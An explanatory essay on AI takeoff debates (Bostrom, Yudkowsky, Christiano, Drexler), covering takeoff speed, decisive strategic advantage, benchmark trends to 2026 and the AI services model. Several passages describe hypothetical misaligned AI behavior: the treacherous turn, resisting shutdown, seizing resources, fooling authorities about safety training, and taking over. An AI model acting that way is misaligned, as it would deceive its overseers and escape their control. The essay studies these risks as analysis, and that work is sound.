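# Gradual takeoff, many developers, and the case for an AI strategy centered on misalignment

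## What was the single-system picture, and how did it make misalignment the central problem?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people it acts for intend. The researchers who first worried about misalignment at length mostly expected that a single AI system, built by a single project, would improve so quickly that every rival would soon stop mattering, and that its goals would then determine the future. This single-system picture is the main support for a misalignment-centered strategy, which treats the misalignment of individual AI systems as the main problem and directs most safety effort at it.

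Two texts give the fullest statement of the picture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had argued for years that self-improving AI would advance abruptly, notably in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, collected the reasoning. A year later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it book length: Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, covered the speed of the transition, the power it might confer and the difficulty of controlling the result. Neither author numbers the steps, and both hedge them, but the argument comes down to four premises:

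1. AI will at some point improve very fast.
2. The first project to reach that point will leave the rest behind.
3. The leading system will act as one goal-directed agent.
4. What that system does will therefore depend on its goals, so aligning it is the main task.

### Premise 1: very fast improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. The argument for expecting a short takeoff goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion."

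Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. At first the effort comes from the programmers and the wider research community. The system's own contribution overtakes theirs at a point he calls the crossover, and from then on each improvement increases the effort going into the next.

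Bostrom gives a worked example of how strong this feedback could be. Suppose outside effort is a constant *c*, and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's capability *I*, so that capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, the rate of improvement becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier.

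Yudkowsky frames the same question using a multiplication factor, *k*, borrowed from nuclear engineering. Here *k* is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy without any one system pulling far ahead, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. If it is far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion. His main reason for expecting a high value is that humans have made all their progress with the same brains. Farming, science and computers all produced gains that built on themselves, but nobody could use those gains to make human brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and thinking.

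Neither author had measurements of these quantities. Bostrom concedes that recalcitrance near human level is poorly understood, and that the first human-level machine might come from a large project running expensive supercomputers, which it could not cheaply add to. He still judges a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

### Premise 2: a lead that rivals cannot close

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the threat of destruction, since the holder may also have to withstand every later attack.

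To estimate how far ahead a leading project might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the fission bomb, satellite launch and the intercontinental missile. The gaps between first and second place ranged from very roughly one month to 60, and three of the six were four months or less. With gaps like these, a takeoff lasting days would probably be over before a runner-up had begun, while one lasting decades would give several projects time to go through it together.

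In the moderate case, a modest lead can become decisive partway through the takeoff. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts one year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months ahead, so it finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader could still win outright.

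All this assumes that the leader's advances stay with the leader. Yudkowsky treats this as the crux of his dispute with Hanson and illustrates it with two cases. China was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Early humans steadily widened their lead over chimpanzees because no human genetic improvement entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He then describes two extreme kinds of takeoff, one local to a single project and one spread across the world.

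| | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing between AI systems | Designs differ too much to trade improvements | Systems trade code and algorithms freely |
| Research | Leading projects keep most of it secret | Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of improvement | The system's changes to itself | The worldwide AI economy and published research |
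| Very large systems | Remain one coordinated process | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Laggards | Even a seven-day gap can become a gulf | Catch up on cheap knowledge |

Yudkowsky leans toward the local column, mostly because he expects returns on self-improvement high enough to outweigh the other rows. That makes premise 2 depend heavily on premise 1. He also grants that Hanson's arguments and the success of open-source chess programs moved him toward taking the global column seriously.

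Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted the premise early on. In a guest note in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he pointed out that a small group with a better technology normally still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

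### Premise 3: one agent with one set of goals

An actor that could dominate the world might not try to. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to try to rule the world. Bostrom lists reasons why human groups hold back, and argues that most of them would apply less strongly to an AI. People rarely stake everything they have on a chance of doubling it, and states will not risk all their territory for a chance of getting ten times more, because additional gains matter less to them the more they have. This might not be true of an AI. People also hesitate to take unprecedented actions when they cannot foresee the outcome, which a superintelligence might be better able to predict.

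The remaining obstacle is internal division. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of them might next turn on the other twenty-five, and anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified agent has no factions to divide it and no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe, and the lack of such employees also helps it keep its lead.

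This seems the least defended of the four premises. The conclusion about factions follows if the AI is a single unified agent, but Bostrom mostly assumes that developers will build one instead of arguing that they will. Grace pointed out at the time that copies of one AI program might together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people and firms could control different copies. She added that this is what usually happens with a new technology.

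### Premise 4: the outcome depends on the system's goals

If the first three premises hold, one agent can do what it likes with the world, so the outcome depends on its goals. Bostrom makes two further claims about those goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not share human values; it could care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and protection from interference. An agent devoted to pi would want computers, and the matter and energy to build them, and it would have reason to remove anyone able to switch it off. This could lead to human extinction even if the agent had no hostility toward humans. Bostrom calls existential catastrophe a plausible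 default outcome but does not claim that it is certain.

Yudkowsky adds that human values are complicated and that leaving out part of them may lose most of the benefit. He compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted.

If these claims are right, researchers would have to solve alignment before takeoff, because a fast takeoff leaves no time to learn from mistakes. They would have to solve it for whichever project is in front, and well enough to clear a threshold, since being slightly safer than the runner-up would help little. They also could not rely on good behavior in testing. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a misaligned system cooperates while it is weak, because that is how it gets released, and acts on its real goals only once nobody can stop it. His book therefore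 spends several chapters on methods for confining a system, giving it acceptable goals and detecting dangerous behavior.

The single-system picture also affects who should act. Yudkowsky considers whether a well-intentioned project could obtain enough money, computing power and talent to stay ahead of less careful ones. Bostrom suggests that activists might concentrate on futures in which governments remain largely oblivious, because private individuals have the most influence there. His book also discusses regulation and relations between competitors, including the danger that a race will lead developers to skimp on safety. But if one system will soon determine the outcome, these matter mainly through their effect on that system. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues likewise described the purpose of their institute, then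 called the Singularity Institute, as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### What Bostrom wrote about multipolar outcomes

An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds the most powerful AI and multipolar if several do. Bostrom did not assume that a unipolar outcome was inevitable. He thought a slow takeoff would very probably involve several projects in parallel, and he devoted a chapter to multipolar scenarios.

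The dangers in that chapter are largely economic, and the economic ones could arise even if every AI system obeyed its owner. *Superintelligence 17*, another installment of the reading group, summarizes the chapter's opening argument, which assumes cheap machine substitutes for human labor, light regulation and secure property. Under those conditions, wages fall to about the cost of the substitute, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Owners of capital receive all of an enormous income, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If newly created people or digital minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until those resources run short.

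Bostrom also asks whether a multipolar world would last, and considers several ways it might later become a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dominant AI, a world democracy, a tyranny or a set of self-enforcing global norms.

The chapter takes up 26 pages, while the chapters on why catastrophe may be the default, how to control a superintelligence and how to choose its values together take up nearly 90. According to the reading group's notes, this small share probably does not reflect a wider consensus, and Hanson is perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

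Alignment still has some value in Yudkowsky's global takeoff, but the stakes of any single success differ from those in a local takeoff, where the result is all or nothing. Somebody must still work out how to build an AI that serves human purposes before the whole population of systems races ahead. Yudkowsky reckons that if one system in a million served those purposes, people might get the use of a millionth of the universe, which is still a great deal of matter and energy.

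### Speed, continuity and the number of actors

Arguments about takeoff often run together three separate matters: how fast progress is, whether it comes in jumps, and how many actors share it.

Fast progress can be continuous. In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems come shortly before each stronger one. The thousandfold growth in 18 months that Bostrom describes is continuous in this sense, because the curve has no jumps. Christiano's "slow takeoff" is also quick by ordinary standards. It means that world output doubles over some four years before it first doubles in one, which could fit within what Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff. Smooth progress can also look sudden from outside. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a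 minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

Continuity does not determine the number of actors either. If a rival follows the same path as the leader some months behind, the gap in capability is however much the leader grew in those months. With capability doubling every 18 months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as its rival. With capability doubling every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. On Bostrom's accelerating curve, when the leader has grown a thousandfold, a rival six months behind has grown a little under fourfold. Premise 2 therefore requires growth that is fast relative to the lead and advances that do not leak, but it does not require a sudden breakthrough. Fast growth does not guarantee a single winner, since Yudkowsky's global takeoff is rapid and still has many participants.

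Critics have often rejected the whole picture at once. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a common complaint that jumps in technology are rare, that no single project will out-innovate the rest of the world, and that coalitions will form against whoever is in front. The first claim is about continuity and the other two are about competition, and any one of them could be true without the others.

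The three main criticisms challenge different premises. The gradual-takeoff argument is that premise 2 is wrong because a leader whose rivals have systems almost as good never gets far enough ahead to dominate them. In the services argument, the engineer Eric Drexler challenges premise 3 by describing advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, with agents as one product among many. Multi-agent arguments challenge premise 4 on the ground that outcomes may depend on interactions among many systems and their owners, even if each system does what its owner intends.

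## Why expect AI progress to be continuous, and has it been?

The case for gradual progress took shape in 2008, when Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff in a series of blog posts that they later published as a book. Hanson expected many people to invent and improve many technologies over decades, each making the next easier, with no single moment of change. Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* credits Paul Christiano with taking over the gradualist side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds." Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

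Whether AI progress is continuous matters for how safety researchers spend their time. In a gradual takeoff, people can see that AI is transforming the world before the most dangerous systems exist. They can test somewhat weaker systems first, and governments have time to react. But many companies and states will shape the outcome, and none will control it. The slower the takeoff researchers expect, the more reason they have to work on steering governments and companies rather than perfecting every technical detail beforehand.

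### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds it first, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the economy and military strength almost as much. If both claims are right, slightly weaker systems will already have changed the world a great deal before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. He thought this pattern had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

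He also argues that a sudden leap would mean everyone had passed up an excellent investment. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and collected six months of extraordinary profits. Someone could also have spent less, sooner, on a smaller but still large military advantage and used it against the eventual leader.

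Christiano defines slow takeoff as a four-year doubling of world output that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, which makes the claim testable. If the two periods could overlap, any one-year doubling would fall inside a four-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%). World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is just under 3% a year.

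To see whether growth has ever failed a test like this, Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for doublings of world output with no earlier doubling over an interval four times as long. The start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one such case. The records are sparse, but a doubling over the relevant 24,000 years seems unlikely. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years just before. Kokotajlo did not count that case, because output had doubled over an earlier 1,200-year interval and had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

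### Objections and replies

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI follows the same course, a chimpanzee-level system will be nearly useless, and no intermediate version will have time to double the economy.

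He replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering. Those abilities hardly affected a chimpanzee's survival, so a simple change that would have greatly improved them could go unused for millions of years. AI developers do want useful systems and would adopt such a change as soon as they could. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates the point with a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales leap when it opens one, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

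Yudkowsky answered that the human case is still evidence about what is possible. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced minds that could later build nuclear plants, with relatively few genetic changes. A small change in design can therefore make a mind much more general, and AI developers might find a similar change. Christiano's reply seems strong enough to show that the analogy can't serve as a forecast, but it doesn't rule out such a jump.

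Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons were discontinuous. A chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Yudkowsky points out that an almost-critical pile existed in Chicago an hour before the first critical one but didn't produce much power, so a precursor can be close in design and have almost none of the effect. Christiano responds that people had strong arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to be discontinuous. Comparably strong arguments would persuade him that AI progress will be discontinuous too, but he had not found any.

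A related worry is that AI may be missing a key insight, and could advance suddenly once someone finds it. Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Bitcoin, which had no predecessor a year earlier with 95% of the ideas and 10% of the transactions. Christiano accepts that individual projects make such leaps all the time, but thinks they rarely move the state of the art in a field where competitors have already spent heavily, because the easy gains are gone. He attributes the fast improvement in Go programs to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had been working on.

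This disagreement depends on how thoroughly funded research explores the approaches that could lead to powerful AI. Christiano expected cumulative research spending in the trillions of dollars, and said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if the field jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky thought the total mattered less because breakthroughs often come from a neglected part of a well-funded field, where someone can invest a billion dollars before anyone else has tried a hundred million.

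The last major objection is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at this before AI that is great at it. In his view, AI would be working at about the pace of human researchers when it overtook them, and its impact might then take around a year to double. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops are not so gradual. His example was two nuclear piles with multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which have almost the same design, but the reaction dies out in the first and runs away in the second.

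The two positions are closer than they sound. Christiano was willing to imagine doubling times that shrink from 12 months to six and then to three. If that halving continued, all the doublings from the 12-month one onward would fit into 24 months, so growth could still run away without any jumps. He also allowed for one kind of hard takeoff, in which people are unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day start doing so.

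### The dispute over GDP

When the two men debated online in 2021, Yudkowsky rejected the economic test. He expected world output to keep growing at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of 20% or 50% growth first. This was partly because he thought regulation would limit AI's effect on output. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little. He thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

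He also expected AI systems to make the treacherous turn that Bostrom described. A system that could conceal 95% of its intentions would have reason to wait until it could conceal all of them, and then to act. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behavior, and the waiting period would look like ordinary slow growth.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on and mostly failed. Christiano predicted that the value of AI coding tools would start small and then roughly double each year, and he thought a year of 10% world economic growth was very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. They could not agree on an observation that would favor Yudkowsky's view before a catastrophe. Christiano thought this disqualified Yudkowsky from claiming a good forecasting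 record. That seems fair, although a theory can be true even if it yields few early predictions.

Kokotajlo made a more general case against using GDP. He argued that people should care about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce AI risk. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might not arrive together. Accelerating the world economy may require AI cheap enough to replace many workers, and years of factory building. But a single system costing a million dollars a day to run might be enough to dominate a government. States might also hoard their best AI, or a misaligned system might persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked.

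Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism, much of which came before world output visibly accelerated. Christiano replied that signs of the acceleration were already visible in the right countries. The population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by the standards of the time, then by 0.39% until 1700 and 0.76% until 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that the most advanced country is a better guide than the whole world and that his example gave less support than he had thought, but he kept his main conclusion.

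Steady progress in AI can still fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part begins at a thousandth of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400% in the fourth. The AI part grew at a constant rate, but world output doubled in one year without first doubling over four. The test therefore depends on how early AI becomes a large share of the economy, as well as on how the technology progresses.

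### What capability measurements show

During the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would even put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of ability estimated from many benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so no single one covers a long period. The paper's statistical method puts models' abilities and the tests' difficulty on one scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. The method makes no assumption about how ability changes over time, and it can detect a sudden acceleration.

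The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best scores among models released by the end of each year were:

| End of year | Best model | Score | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 16.5 |
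| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 11.7 |

No model in this series was a sudden leap, but progress did speed up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The early scores are uncertain; GPT-4's, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

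A closer look suggests there was also a modest jump in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and tested how well each one, fitted only to earlier results, predicted later ones. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not settle whether this was a true break.

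Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

One of the three accelerating measures comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It originally found that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that METR's updated estimate shows much faster growth since 2024, at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months or so. People disagree about whether progress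 has sped up again since then. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at the developer Anthropic, but it also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who saw no sign of acceleration in September 2026.

Scores on individual benchmarks can rise far more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, in March, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

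A score can jump like this even when underlying ability rises steadily. In the model that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, the chance that a system with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a system five units below the difficulty succeeds less than 1% of the time, one at the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one five units above it succeeds more than 99% of the time. As ability rises steadily through those ten units, half of the improvement in the score comes in little more than a fifth of the climb. Scores on a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard will therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. This may be what happened with ARC-AGI-3, though the gap between the two setups shows that the surrounding software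 mattered too.

For some purposes, the score that jumps suddenly is the one that matters. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argues that the mathematical advances AI produced in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. Even if a well-chosen index had risen smoothly, that would matter little to mathematicians whose field changed in a month. Yudkowsky made this point about continuity, and Christiano now worries that machine learning research could change just as suddenly.

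### What the economy shows

The economic evidence is much less favorable to Christiano's 2018 forecast. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in a strong recent quarter, according to the Axios report *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. At that rate, output doubles in about 16 years. The figure covers one quarter in one country, and Christiano's test concerns the whole world, but a slow takeoff should be easiest to see in the leading AI country, and growth there is far below 19%.

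The test has not failed yet, because output has not doubled in one year either. But there may be little time left to pass it. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2029, passing would require world output to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. After growth of roughly 3% in both 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by nearly 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Christiano's own expectations now leave little time for a gradual takeoff. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, someone will within a year have a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. If that happened, weaker systems would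 not have time to double world output over four years first. Mowshowitz finds that Christiano describes a world remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. The timing matters because Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform the world before the most powerful AI arrived.

Slow adoption probably explains part of the gap between AI's capabilities and its effect on economic growth so far. *My AI Opinions*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. Personal computers were invaluable at most jobs about 20 years before most jobs had them, although AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure. If capabilities keep improving quickly while adoption takes a decade, GDP will be a late indicator of AI progress, much as Yudkowsky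 and Kokotajlo said.

### Why both camps can claim the record

Gradualists can point to a long series of weaker systems that preceded today's. Weak coding assistants came before useful ones, as Christiano predicted in 2021, and AI began to help with AI research well before it could do all of that research. Developers have had years of experience with systems less dangerous than their successors. This record gives little support to the view that powerful AI would emerge from an obscure project, with no similar systems that were commercially valuable.

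Yudkowsky's side can point to the abrupt changes in particular fields, and to GDP, which has stayed close to its earlier trend while AI went from writing simple programs to solving famous mathematical problems. His more confident claims were also about systems well beyond human level, which he thought would behave differently from earlier systems. Smooth progress up to that point is compatible with what he said, even if he often sounded as though he expected progress to be less smooth.

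The record supports continuity in overall AI capability, with a marked acceleration and perhaps one modest jump. It counts against the expectation that economic transformation would provide years of warning. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research, the period the original dispute was mainly about.

### From continuous progress to comparable rivals

Even if continuity holds through that period, premise 2 of the single-system picture could still be true. Christiano argues that whatever a world-ending system can do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. But his argument is consistent with the leading developer owning all of those earlier systems, as previous versions of its own model.

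The conclusion that rivals will have similar technology at similar times also requires that they follow the same path and are not far behind. Christiano's argument about investment supports this assumption, since a profitable path attracts competitors. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the chip industry, where progress is incremental and competition is intense, yet the manufacturer TSMC had stayed ahead. The chip designer Nvidia was selling graphics processors at a markup that Christiano himself estimated to be tenfold. Christiano thought Nvidia's lead had lasted because the market had been too small to be worth competing for, and he expected the lead to erode. But he admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to challenge Nvidia more aggressively.

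At the rates Epoch AI estimates, a six-month lead amounted to about 4 points on its index before April 2024 and about 7.5 points afterward. Continuous progress keeps rivals comparable only if lead times stay short relative to the pace of progress. If progress accelerates, lead times have to shrink to keep the gap from growing.

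## What does Drexler's AI services model change?

Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought it was a mistake to picture advanced AI as a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets out his alternative, the AI services model.

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include translating a document, designing an aircraft and checking someone else's design for faults. Drexler calls the full set Comprehensive AI Services because together the services would cover everything a general AI could do, up to superhuman level, including developing new services. The model allows for agents but leaves out the single agent of premise 3, which has all these abilities at once, rewrites itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Drexler offers the model partly as a description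 of how AI was already developing and partly as advice to continue that way.

### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler accepts that AI could improve AI at an explosive rate. His argument that this doesn't require a self-improving agent has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research and development (R&D) that are not yet automatic are human tasks.
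3. Therefore, advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all of AI R&D, bit by bit.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is an assumption. The conclusion follows for anyone who accepts it, regardless of how fast automation proceeds or which tasks are automated first. Drexler could already point to programs that searched for better neural network designs, training settings and algorithms for adjusting a network during training. People still had to tell these programs where to search, and he expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought partial automation could speed up research considerably, because testing and combining many small ideas is routine but very important work.

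In Drexler's model, AI development can speed up without any system improving itself. One system might design chips while others develop training algorithms or benchmarks, and each would help researchers build the next generation of tools. The feedback gets faster as people automate more of the steps, and Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace. The services model is therefore compatible with a very fast takeoff.

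### Development, application and the translation example

Drexler separates the process that develops an AI system from the system that customers use. A translation service, for example, doesn't need the tools used for AI research. Its developers can use far more data and computing power to build it than it will use on any one job. They can also test a fixed version thoroughly before release.

Drexler uses self-driving cars to illustrate the advantages of separating learning from performing. A thousand cars that send their data to a central developer gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and they share the cost of training. The developer then sends improved software to all of them. People have to learn and perform with the same brain, and Drexler thinks this leads them to assume that a highly intelligent machine must also keep changing itself.

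Drexler's main example of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe is translation. The system receives a text, produces another text, and is finished. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would make the translation better. But Drexler writes that well-optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination," because if developers optimize the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it doesn't spend on translating is waste.

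Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis against the instrumental convergence thesis. If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, its goal could be to translate one page in the next few seconds. A system with that goal has little to gain from acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. These strategies mainly help agents whose goals extend indefinitely into the future.

This is a good argument that powerful systems *can* have narrow goals, but a weaker one that they will, because it assumes that training produces the goal the developers intended. A system with a different goal might also translate well, at least while its developers were testing it. Pressure for efficiency makes a system less likely to learn a different goal if it is small and specialized, but is less reassuring about a large system trained to do almost everything.

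### Why self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness

In the single-system picture, a self-improving agent is so valuable that someone will almost certainly build one. Drexler argues that as AI services improve, such agents become easier to build, but there is less reason to build them.

An AI system would have to be good at AI development before it could turn itself into a superintelligence. Its developers could use that ability to speed up their ordinary research, and Drexler doesn't see what they would gain by instead putting it inside an opaque agent that rewrites itself. Customers want specific tasks done, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. If development services can supply a system for any such task on request, a general agent adds nothing.

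The agent would also be harder to build, because one autonomous system would have to perform every function. It would be harder to check as well. With separate components, developers can test each one, restrict the information it receives, compare rival designs and have some systems criticize the work of others.

Drexler thinks somebody will probably build a general self-modifying agent unless others actively prevent it, since so many people want to realize the old dream of AI. He also says there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

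### What is left of the misalignment problem

In his preface, Drexler says the work as a whole suggests that problems about what AI systems might choose to do are "relatively tractable." It draws more attention to what humans might choose to do with AI. He still wants researchers to study agents, both to find safe ways to build them and to learn which combinations of components might be dangerous. He lists these risks:

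- People could use AI services to build dangerous agents.
- Criminals and other bad actors would become more capable, in ways that are partly impossible to foresee.
- Useful applications could threaten jobs, businesses, privacy or military security without anyone intending harm.
- Companies could sell products that people welcome but that harm them, such as more addictive games.
- Services working together could begin to behave like an agent, although nobody designed them to.

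The first and last risks involve misalignment, but the other three could arise even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. Drexler adds that people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, which he considers a particularly difficult problem.

In *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander connects the list to Christiano's concern that AI may be naturally better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vaguer ones, such as giving a website's users something valuable. If so, AI services would strengthen some of society's worse tendencies more than its better ones.

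Drexler argues that the world could be ready for a misaligned superintelligent agent. Bostrom had described "superpowers," such as hacking and strategic planning, that might let an AI take over. He defined an agent as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. Drexler points out that whether an agent has a superpower therefore depends on its surroundings. For example, a superintelligent hacker has no hacking superpower if equally capable systems already protect the world's computers.

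Drexler sketches how people might prepare. AI systems would compete to design attacks and defenses, in simulations that favor the attackers. Defenders would deploy the defenses that worked in advance, with far more resources than they expected to need. They would then monitor the physical capabilities of anyone who might be a threat and intervene where necessary. None of this requires solving the problem of aligning a general agent. Drexler admits that it raises large questions about law and political order, which he leaves open.

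Timing is a more serious difficulty. The defenders need a period when they have superintelligent services and nobody has yet built a hostile agent. Drexler gives reasons to think the services could come first, but much less reason to expect a long gap. Once a strategic planning service exists, somebody could connect it to one that carries out plans and give both access to the internet. Even if agents offered no commercial advantage, anyone who hoped to take over the world before the defenses were ready would have a strong motive to build one.

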